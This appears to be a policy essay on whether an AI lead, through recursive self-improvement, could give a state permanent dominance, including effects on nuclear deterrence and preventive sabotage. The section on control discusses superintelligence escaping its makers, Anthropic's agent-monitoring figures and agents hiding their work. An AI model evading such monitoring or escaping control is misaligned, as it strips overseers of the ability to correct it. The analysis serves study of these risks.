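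A modern codebreaker could read messages and also forge digital signatures, which would let them send commands to other people's machines. Because the same few public-key systems protect banks, phones and software updates, such an attack could reach a whole economy, which no wartime codebreaker could do. But armed forces can protect their most important links with secret keys that they deliver by hand, which don't depend on public-key mathematics. The codebreaker's advantage would be greatest in the first days, before the victim noticed, and against whoever had been slowest to replace the vulnerable systems.

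## Whether self-improving AI could make a small lead permanent

Advantages in hacking and codebreaking wear off as rivals catch up. An AI lead might last longer, because AI can help build better AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still cleverer machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This is now usually called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and says in *When AI builds itself* that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

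### From a lead of months to dominance

Bostrom made the fullest early version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He expressed the speed of AI progress as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

In one model, the rate of AI progress equals the skilled effort that goes into improving AI (optimisation power) divided by how hard AI is to improve (recalcitrance). Once AI supplies most of that effort, every improvement increases optimisation power. If recalcitrance rises more slowly, progress accelerates.

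Bostrom then compared the length of this takeoff with the gap between rivals in earlier technology races, usually a few months to a few years. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before the runner-up begins. If it lasts decades, others have time to catch up. He thought either outcome was possible if it lasts months or years.

Aschenbrenner considered AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to make ten years of progress in AI methods in one year. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes his argument that a lead of "mere months could be decisive", because AI could go from human-level to far beyond it within months.

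In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned a similar forecast into a month-by-month story. AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. Chinese spies steal an American model early in the year, and the leading American company is then afraid to slow down. In one ending the company carries on and AI takes over the world, while in the other it slows down and keeps control. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

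All these versions need the same four premises:

1. AI becomes able to do most of the work of AI research.
2. Progress then speeds up enormously.
3. A lead of months becomes a very large gap in capability.
4. The leader uses the gap to dominate its rivals before they catch up.

### The arithmetic of a seven-month lag

If capability doubles at a steady rate, the leader's advantage over a follower is

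ratio = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to a follower seven months behind |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 2.2 times |
| 3 months | 5 times |
| 1 month | 128 times |

The same lag can therefore be trivial or overwhelming.

This calculation needs a unit of capability that can double, which a test score usually can't. Researchers often use effective compute, the computing power that a model would have needed if its makers had used older methods. Aschenbrenner's ten years of progress equal an increase of about 100,000 times in effective compute. If that happened in one year, a seven-month lead would give the leader 100,000^(7/12), or about 825, times as much effective compute, though not necessarily an AI 825 times as useful. He compares the full factor of 100,000 to the difference between GPT-2, which struggled to write a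 coherent page in 2019, and GPT-4, which passed professional exams in 2023. On that scale, the follower would be behind by slightly more than half of that difference.

Nothing in the formula makes a lead permanent. If the doubling time stays the same, so does the ratio. If progress keeps accelerating, the ratio grows, but if AI eventually reaches some limit, the follower reaches it seven months later and the gap closes. A leader that wanted a permanent advantage would probably have to act before the follower caught up. Amadori and colleagues describe how it might force every other AI programme to stop, through threats or an attack. Aschenbrenner hopes that China will instead see that it has lost and accept a deal that limits the spread of superintelligence.

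In 2023 Anthropic told investors that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models have since been trained, and the best public Chinese models are still only about six months behind the best American ones. Someone who expects a permanent lead could reply that AI had barely begun to automate research when those models were trained, and that its effect on the lead should appear from now on.

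### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

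"Led" means AI does most of a task from a general instruction while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work Anthropic measured, but it had not reached full autonomy in any of it.

Claude rated its own contribution, which is the obvious weakness. The jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent could also exaggerate the change, because many tasks may have only just crossed the line between "collaborated" and "led". And the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress, because deciding which experiment to run can matter more than the hundred routine jobs that follow.

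METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has produced the best outside evidence. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewed about fifteen employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's staff wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and are confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it.

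Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other laboratories. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to train for than most real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could show a single jump, at Mythos, with no other change in pace. A sustained acceleration is hard to deny only when the unreleased models are included.

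If AI progress doubled in pace only in the United States, the gap with China would widen quickly. Suppose China starts six months behind and keeps its old pace. After a year, American laboratories have made two years of progress at the old pace and Chinese laboratories have made one, so China would need 18 more months at that pace to reach the level American laboratories have now reached. Lag is usually measured by how long ago American models were at China's current level, and that measure would show a gap of only nine months.

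The gap between public American and Chinese models had not visibly widened by July 2026, when Kimi K3 came out. Chinese laboratories may have sped up too, since they also use AI to write code and can learn from American models. The gap may also have grown in models that American companies have not released.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled overall progress, researchers must have become far more than twice as productive. She works at METR but took no part in its assessment.

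AI progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Better methods depend on researchers and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress in methods rises with the square root of research labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

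Self-reports are weak confirmation, however. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Estimates of how much researchers' productivity must rise to double the pace of progress also vary widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about fivefold, while Anthropic had suggested closer to fortyfold. If Anthropic's figure is right, even a twelvefold gain for researchers could not have doubled the pace of progress by itself, and something else must have contributed.

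### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts five days after METR published. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasters say it will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029.

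They used several methods, including these:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in Anthropic's automation ratings | Late 2027 |
| Extend researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's simulation and keep only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

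The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data. If Anthropic is unusual, or if the past year's acceleration was temporary, several of them would be wrong for the same reason. Even the most aggressive version of the group's simulation had given less than a 4 percent chance of this much acceleration by November. That error is a good reason to change the forecast, but the new forecast comes from the same simulation, which is now harder to trust.

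The group's record is also mixed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. They now think AI's effect on research is five months ahead of the scenario. In *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, which uses evidence up to November 2025, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) considered 2030 to 2040 a plausible window for AGI but allowed that it could come earlier.

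### What could slow self-improvement down

Automating most of a job makes the rest of it the bottleneck. At Anthropic, human review of code became the slow step once Claude was writing most of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI does 90 percent of the work ten times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes only

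1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 10) ≈ 5.3

times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not push this above ten. Proponents expect AI to take over the remaining tenth as well. In one Anthropic experiment, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

Diminishing returns are harder to dismiss. Imagine a laboratory with a fixed number of chips, where AI does all the research and more efficient software lets the same chips do more of it. Let *r* be the number of times that software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

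2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 percent as long as the last, and progress explodes. If *r* is 0.75, each takes 26 percent longer, and progress slows down even though AI does all the work. The second premise therefore requires *r* to stay above 1 for a long time. Nobody knows its value for today's AI research, and it could fall as the easy ideas run out. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

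Physical production also limits how quickly a lead can grow. Amadori and colleagues report that believers in dominance expect AI to overcome compute shortages by designing better chips and speeding up their production. But a batch of advanced chips takes roughly three months to make, and a new factory takes years to build. A leader seven months ahead could make about two rounds of chips designed by its better AI before the follower had the same AI. Weapons take even longer to produce. Negele and colleagues add that AI has made less progress with physical tasks than with intellectual ones, so robots may not be ready to build the factories.

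Like Ding, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They add in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people won't hand important decisions to systems they haven't tested in real conditions. They also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. On their view, a laboratory could make great progress on benchmarks without improving factories or armies much, so the fourth premise fails even if the first three hold.

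This argument applies poorly to AI laboratories, though, because they own the models, their staff are eager to use them, and no regulator has to approve each experiment. AI research could therefore become fully automated while hospitals were still negotiating their first AI contracts. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger for what happens after the research, because a state can't dominate another with research alone. The exception is software such as cyberweapons.

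### Followers can take the method

Theft would weaken the argument for a permanent lead, which assumes that followers have to repeat the leader's work. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic evidently worries about copying too, since it told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

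Fast progress makes stealing a model more valuable, but the stolen model also becomes outdated sooner. If AI capability doubled every month, a country that needed three months to steal a model and get it running would still be behind by a factor of eight. It would also need chips to use the model. China has much less compute, so it could run far fewer automated researchers with the same model. This is the best reply to the objection that leaks would erase a lead, because once AI does the research, compute limits the number of researchers as well as experiments, and the country with more chips could pull ahead again after every theft.

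That reply applies better to a country than to a company. Several American companies share those chips, and the company closest behind the American leader is usually also American. The United States would have a national lead only if its government could direct these companies or get them to cooperate. China might find it easier to pool its smaller supply of chips.

### Whether the leader can control what it builds

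A state can't dominate others with a superintelligence it doesn't control. Amadori and colleagues identify control as the central assumption of the dominance argument. Many people accept the argument's claims about how quickly superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be, but reject this assumption. They conclude that superintelligence will escape its makers and disempower or kill everyone, including the country that won the race.

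Lifland and colleagues say companies are "not on track" to make a superhuman AI researcher pursue the goals its makers intend, and that letting a misaligned one build its successors would be extremely dangerous. Errors could then build up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a possible future in which rare cases of misalignment become "more frequent but less understood until we lose control".

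People already see little of what Anthropic's AI agents do. In August 2026 the agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated system blocked about one in 47,000 of them, IT之家 reports. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. This may be adequate for today's models, whose worst mistakes are usually recoverable. It would be much less reassuring if the agents were designing the next model and could hide what they were doing.

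Proponents reply that a lead makes caution possible. Aschenbrenner wants a healthy American lead partly so that laboratories can slow down at the most dangerous moment without letting China pass them. That is a reasonable argument for a long lead, but the leader would have to choose between spending those months on safety and using them to stay ahead. With monthly doubling, stopping for three months to test a model would cut a 128-fold advantage to 16-fold, and stopping for seven would end it. A government would be tempted to skip the tests if it didn't know exactly how far behind its rival was.

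## Whether AI could defeat nuclear deterrence

Even a state that firmly controlled a superintelligence would have to deal with nuclear-armed rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output. Yet the United States can't make either country give up anything its leaders consider vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed these limits on the podcast 80,000 Hours. They think resolve matters more than strength in deciding disputes between nuclear powers.

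An AI lead could make the United States much richer and better armed without overcoming nuclear deterrence. To dominate China or Russia, the United States would have to remove their second-strike capability, which is their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI might help it find submarines, track mobile missiles, disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or shoot down missiles after launch.

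### The forces that have to survive

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give these estimates for January 2026:

| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles | 400 | 324 | 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |
| Missiles those submarines can carry | 280 | 208 | 72 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 60 | 20 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
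| All usable warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |

All American land-based missiles are in silos at known locations, so the United States relies on submarines for missiles that would survive an attack. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks. Of China's 475 launchers for intercontinental missiles, 132 are mobile and the rest are silos.

China's nuclear forces are less secure than the number of launchers suggests, because China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from the missiles. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues think Xi Jinping is unlikely to hand over warheads to the military in normal times because of his purge of senior officers. A surprise attack in peacetime could therefore concentrate on storage sites and submarines. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* adds that China's reliance on silos leaves it more vulnerable to a disarming strike than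 the numbers imply.

But the silos complicate an attack. The Pentagon thinks China has put missiles in more than 100 of its roughly 320 new silos. An attacker that couldn't tell which ones were loaded would have to hit them all. In a crisis, Beijing could also fit warheads to its missiles and move its mobile launchers out of their bases, so the attacker would do best to strike before anyone expected a war.

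### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest of these weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater. Sound travels much further, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide with each other (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean.

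AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sensors, such as underwater microphones, instruments that detect the magnetic effect of a steel hull, and satellites that look for wakes. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes large fleets of radar satellites, supplemented by laser satellites that could see up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine continuously. Today's drones can't run long enough for this, and many would have to operate in waters the enemy defends. Better software can't recover a signal completely hidden by noise, and a more sensitive detector produces more false alarms.

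The defender can add to the confusion by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. China and Russia also keep their missile submarines near home, in areas known as bastions, where aircraft, ships, mines and fixed sensors can protect them. Stefanick argues that AI will help most in these areas, because a navy can install and maintain sensors much more easily near its own coast than near an enemy's. The American attack submarine fleet, the main threat to the bastions, shrank from 96 boats in 1985 to 50 in 2022. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

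From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But it was never good enough to destroy all of them at once. China's six missile submarines are a more plausible target than America's 14, but each of China's can carry 12 missiles, so even one survivor could do terrible damage.

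Stefanick's forecast assumes that both sides' technology improves at a similar pace. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI imagine that by 2030 AI has made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. Sensors in 2040 would then be as advanced as those otherwise expected in 2130. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to serve until late this century. In this example, before the twelfth had gone on its first patrol, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what planners had expected the submarines to face at the end of their service.

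The example illustrates how poorly a long building programme could suit a period of rapid research, but it is not a forecast. Once researchers knew how to make such a sensor, a navy would still have to build millions of them and deploy them in the Pacific. Faster research could also produce better decoys and quieter machinery for submarines. Still, a navy can replace its sensors several times during the life of one submarine, so the side hunting submarines could gain a temporary advantage.

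In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet doubt that the United States could modify its existing weapons quickly enough, since even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. They would prefer that it prepare many different ways of retaliating, including weapons it has designed but chosen not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race.

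### Tracking mobile missiles

A truck carrying a missile is easy to destroy if the attacker knows exactly where it is. But it can move while the attacking warhead is in flight. The number of warheads needed to cover everywhere it might have gone is at least

(speed × time ÷ radius of destruction)²

Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive and can disable launchers within 5 kilometres. The launcher could be up to 20 kilometres from where it started, so the attacker needs (20 ÷ 5)² = 16 warheads to cover that area. Attacking all 132 of China's mobile intercontinental launchers would take 2,112 warheads, more than the United States has deployed.

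AI might reduce that number to two by using maps, satellite images and the launcher's past movements to rule out 90 percent of the area. Two warheads would also be enough if they arrived in ten minutes, and Pimpale thinks submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories could do that from 2,000 kilometres away. The United States probably has more surveillance data than its analysts can read, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide useful pictures for training AI to recognise them.

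China has countermeasures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's, and many are cheap. It could hide launchers in tunnels, put netting over roads, or build decoys that look and drive like real launchers. In a war, it could also attack the satellites. Doubling the speed of the launchers in the example would raise the number of warheads the attacker needs for each one from 16 to 64.

Recent wars give some reason to think that an attacker could destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they are used. In June 2025, Israel badly damaged Iran's ability to launch ballistic missiles, and Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers at their bases. But Iran kept firing missiles until the ceasefire. Destroying most of an enemy's launchers can be a great success in a conventional war, but a few surviving launchers with nuclear missiles could destroy cities.

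### Disabling the order to fire

An attacker might not need to destroy every missile if it could stop the order to launch. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, radio stations and airborne command posts. The Modern War Institute at West Point counts more than 250. AI could help an attacker find the mobile command posts, but it wouldn't help much against bunkers 700 metres underground, because a direct nuclear hit might not destroy them.

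Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider hacking the most plausible way for AI to interfere with nuclear command, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would need access to some of the world's best-protected networks and would probably have to keep it for a long time. If the victim discovered the intrusion, it might conclude that a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker could rehearse only on a simulation built from incomplete information.

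Some states have prepared for their leaders to be killed or cut off. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation. The commander opens it if the country appears to have been destroyed. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for launching a retaliatory strike if the leadership can no longer give the order.

AI could also become part of the defender's command system. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI is now used mainly for support work, such as maintenance and training, rather than for launch decisions. The United States and China have promised to keep humans in control of those decisions. Russia has been more ambiguous, and North Korea said in 2022 that it would retaliate "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

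The promises are vague because, as the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes, nuclear states have no agreed definition of keeping a "human in the loop". A president could make the final decision but rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way, and the AI could give dangerous advice in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading AI models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. The opposing model backed down after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats or attacks. Human leaders might behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test AI advisers carefully before a government depends on them.

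### Missile defence

Missile defence could intercept the missiles that survived a first strike. Interceptors would have to hit warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, usually within 30 minutes of launch. Decoys make this much harder, because a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead in space, where no air slows it down. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on defences that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

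AI could get better at telling warheads from decoys, but a rival could disguise its missile tests so that the AI learned the wrong differences. The rival could also avoid missile defences by smuggling a bomb into an enemy port, or by using a weapon like Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing and that could cross an ocean.

Pimpale's case for missile defence is mainly about cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. If AI reduced the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile stayed at the same price, the defender could afford to keep building. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating engineering and administration.

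His own figures suggest that this would be difficult. At the two space companies he examines, research and administration make up roughly 50 to 70 percent of spending. Making all of that work free would cut total costs only two- or threefold. For a tenfold cut, AI would also have to reduce production costs by about 70 to 80 percent. Some parts could become that much cheaper. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Metal, fuel and factory work would be harder to make cheaper.

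The calculation also holds only if the other side lacks the same cheap engineering. If China got equally good AI six months later, its missiles and decoys would become cheaper too, long before the United States could build tens of thousands of interceptors.

### How close to perfect an attack must be

If an attacker strikes 100 launchers, each carrying one missile, and destroys each launcher independently with probability *p*, the chance that none survives is *p*^100.

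*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such an attack would be worth the risk. If π is the chance of preventing all retaliation, *D* is the cost of suffering retaliation and *I* is the cost of the attack itself, the prize must be worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) ÷ π

The last column of the table sets *I* at 1 and *D* at 100.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives | Prize needed |
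|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | about 17,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 176 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 12 |

An attacker with a 95 percent success rate against each launcher would almost certainly suffer retaliation. At 99.9 percent, a disarming strike would probably work, but the attacker would still have a 10 percent chance of losing at least one city.

Missile defence would considerably improve the attacker's odds. If the attacker destroyed 95 percent of the launchers and could shoot down 90 percent of the remaining missiles, each original missile would have a 0.5 percent chance of getting through. The chance that none of the 100 did would be 0.995^100, or about 61 percent. An imperfect first strike and an imperfect missile defence can therefore threaten deterrence much more together than either does alone.

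All these results assume that the launchers fail independently, which would not be true if they shared a weakness. Suppose all 100 launchers depend on one command link, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of cutting it. Each launcher still has a 95 percent chance of being disabled, but they all fail together, so the chance of no retaliation is 95 percent rather than the 0.6 percent it would be if they failed independently. Backup radios and orders given in advance make it much less likely that every launcher will fail for the same reason.

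A single failure can also affect all of the attacker's strikes at once. Suppose its AI normally locates launchers well enough to destroy each with 99.9 percent probability, but there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of decoy has made its targeting fail completely. The chance of a perfect strike falls from 90 percent to about 81 percent. The attacker can't measure that 10 percent risk by testing, because it doesn't know what the enemy has hidden.

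Strategists disagree about whether an attack on a nuclear arsenal has to be perfect. Under the theory of mutually assured destruction, destroying 90 percent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent, or 62 of China's 620 warheads, could still devastate the attacker. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think an enemy will take American threats more seriously if it believes the United States could limit the damage. Better technology can't settle the disagreement, because it is about what leaders would accept.

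A president would still have to trust the AI before ordering a disarming strike, and Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on a system's ability to find every Chinese weapon. Pimpale thinks very accurate, low-yield warheads could reduce the deaths from such a strike to tens of thousands, which would weaken the moral barrier to launching it. But these warheads wouldn't reduce the harm to the attacker if its intelligence was wrong.

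### Hiders, finders and the limits of data

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes the most general argument that hidden weapons will survive. Lin (2025), reviewing Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, explains why more data won't necessarily reveal everything. Some of the data will be false, and whoever is searching needs a theory of what to ignore, which the data can't supply. Combining more observations also takes more computing, and in the worst cases the work grows so fast that no computer could finish it in time to be useful.

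Lin accepts that real battles may be easier than the worst cases, and that an approximate answer is often good enough. An approximate answer is less likely to be good enough for a disarming strike than for an ordinary battle, because missing one launcher in 100 could be disastrous. But Geist's argument doesn't prove that finding 132 trucks is one of the impossibly hard cases.

His argument about deception is stronger. The hider knows its own weapons and can test which tricks conceal them, while the finder has to guess. AI could produce false radio traffic, insert fake images into satellite feeds, or control underwater drones that sound like submarines. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of physical decoys to waste each other's ammunition. The Modern War Institute expects AI to speed up the contest between hiders and finders without ending it, and thinks any decisive lead may be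 "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time".

Those who expect deterrence to fail can argue that even a brief advantage might be enough. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that such an advantage could arise if AI advanced faster than rivals could adapt. They point out that Washington could greatly improve its analysis of existing intelligence without China noticing. By contrast, thousands of new satellites or interceptors would be visible years before they were ready.

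A sudden improvement in software is therefore the most worrying possibility, particularly if the opposing nuclear force is small and not on alert. But the attacker would still need accurate weapons, working plans and a leader willing to order the attack while the advantage lasted. On present evidence, a lead of about six months in AI models is far too short for the large construction projects that Pimpale describes, and nobody has shown that better software alone could find China's submarines and launchers.

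### Fear of losing a second strike

States can react to a threat before it exists. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that as disarming strikes become more feasible, every nuclear power will have to assume that its weapons are at greater risk. China can't inspect the AI that American intelligence agencies use, and the United States can't easily prove that this AI can't find submarines. Chinese planners therefore have reason to plan as if it can, even if American planners have no confidence in it.

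Many of the obvious precautions make accidents more likely. A state might fit warheads to missiles in peacetime, let junior commanders launch them, or drive its mobile launchers faster. It might also plan to launch its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, which is known as launch on warning. The Pentagon believes China is already developing this option, though Beijing says it will never use nuclear weapons first.

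According to the Pentagon, China's satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, Chinese leaders have about 26 minutes to check the warning and decide how to respond. If it took ten minutes, they would have about six. A government that feared such an attack would be tempted to hand more of the checking to AI, and a false alarm would be harder to catch in time.

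Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are less likely to use AI in such dangerous ways when they are confident that their weapons would survive an attack. If he is right, the American government could increase the risk of nuclear war by boasting that its AI can find every Chinese missile, even if the boast is false.

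## How a rival can respond to a growing lead

A government that fears for its nuclear deterrent can protect its missiles and also try to reduce the AI lead that threatens them. An AI lead brings dominance only if rivals fail to stop it, copy it or bargain over it. Chinese laboratories already copy a good deal through distillation and published research. If the lead grew, a follower might not be able to copy fast enough, so sabotage and bargaining could matter more.

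### When an attack makes sense

Suppose Beijing believes there is a probability *p* that American AI will let the United States dominate China, which would cost China a loss *L*. It could attack American data centres first. The attack would cost *C* in retaliation and lost trade whether or not it succeeded, and would have a probability *q* of working. If China waits, its expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it attacks, its expected loss is *C* + (1 − *q*) × *p* × *L*. Attacking is therefore the better choice only if

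*C* < *q* × *p* × *L*

If *C* is 30, *L* is 100 and *q* is 0.5, China should attack only if it thinks the chance of being dominated is above 60 percent. The answer depends heavily on whether the attack would work:

| Chance that the attack works | China attacks only if its chance of being dominated is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 30% or less | never |

An attack with a 50 percent chance of success would also not be worthwhile if the rival's losses from attacking doubled to 60. A leading country with nuclear weapons can threaten far greater losses than that.

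Beijing's estimate of *p* depends on how AI improves. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI compare two extremes. If AI improves gradually as countries put more resources into it, the weaker side loses by attacking and can tolerate the consequences of waiting. If AI improves abruptly, so that a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the weaker side has a much stronger reason to strike. In the example, an attacker loses 30 by attacking and gains only 5 if *p* is 10 percent, but gains 40 if *p* is 80 percent. An intermediate case is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few areas such as hacking. It would frighten a rival less than general superiority, but it could also give either side better tools for sabotage.

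Gradual progress also makes an attack less likely in a way the formula leaves out. A state that expects slow change can wait a few months and decide again, but one that expects a sudden jump may think this is its last chance to act. American predictions of imminent dominance could therefore make an attack more likely if the rival believes them, even if they are wrong.

In the past, states seem to have attacked weapons programmes mostly when the target couldn't hit back hard. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. In 1963 and 1964, when China had no nuclear weapons, the United States considered attacking its nuclear sites and sounded out Moscow about it, but let China's first test go ahead. An attack on AI projects in the United States or China today would be an attack on a nuclear power.

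Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give further reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because of the island's chip factories.

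The same reasoning applies to Washington if China gets ahead. Stokes advises Washington to prepare to stop a Chinese AGI project or steal its technology. This is sensible contingency planning, but Chinese planners could draw the same conclusion about an American project, and each side's preparations would look threatening to the other.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang turned this temptation into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. It works in four steps:

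1. A state discovers that a rival is trying to build a superintelligence that would dominate everyone else.
2. It decides that its survival is at risk either way. A rival that controlled the superintelligence could subdue it, and a rival that lost control could endanger everyone.
3. It sabotages the project, by covertly spoiling the training of the AI, by open cyberattack or, as a last resort, by bombing data centres.
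4. Every state expects this response, so none of them makes the attempt.

A rival can threaten to sabotage the leader's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because sabotage is relatively easy. The paper combines MAIM with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and strengthening each country's own economy and armed forces. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the possible targets include energy infrastructure as well as computing.

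If a state would lose 5 instead of 30 by carrying out a covert operation, and the operation still has an even chance of working, sabotage becomes worthwhile at a much lower chance of being dominated, anything above 10 percent. That makes the threat of sabotage more believable. But a state might also act on a vague suspicion, and the victim might not agree that the attack was small.

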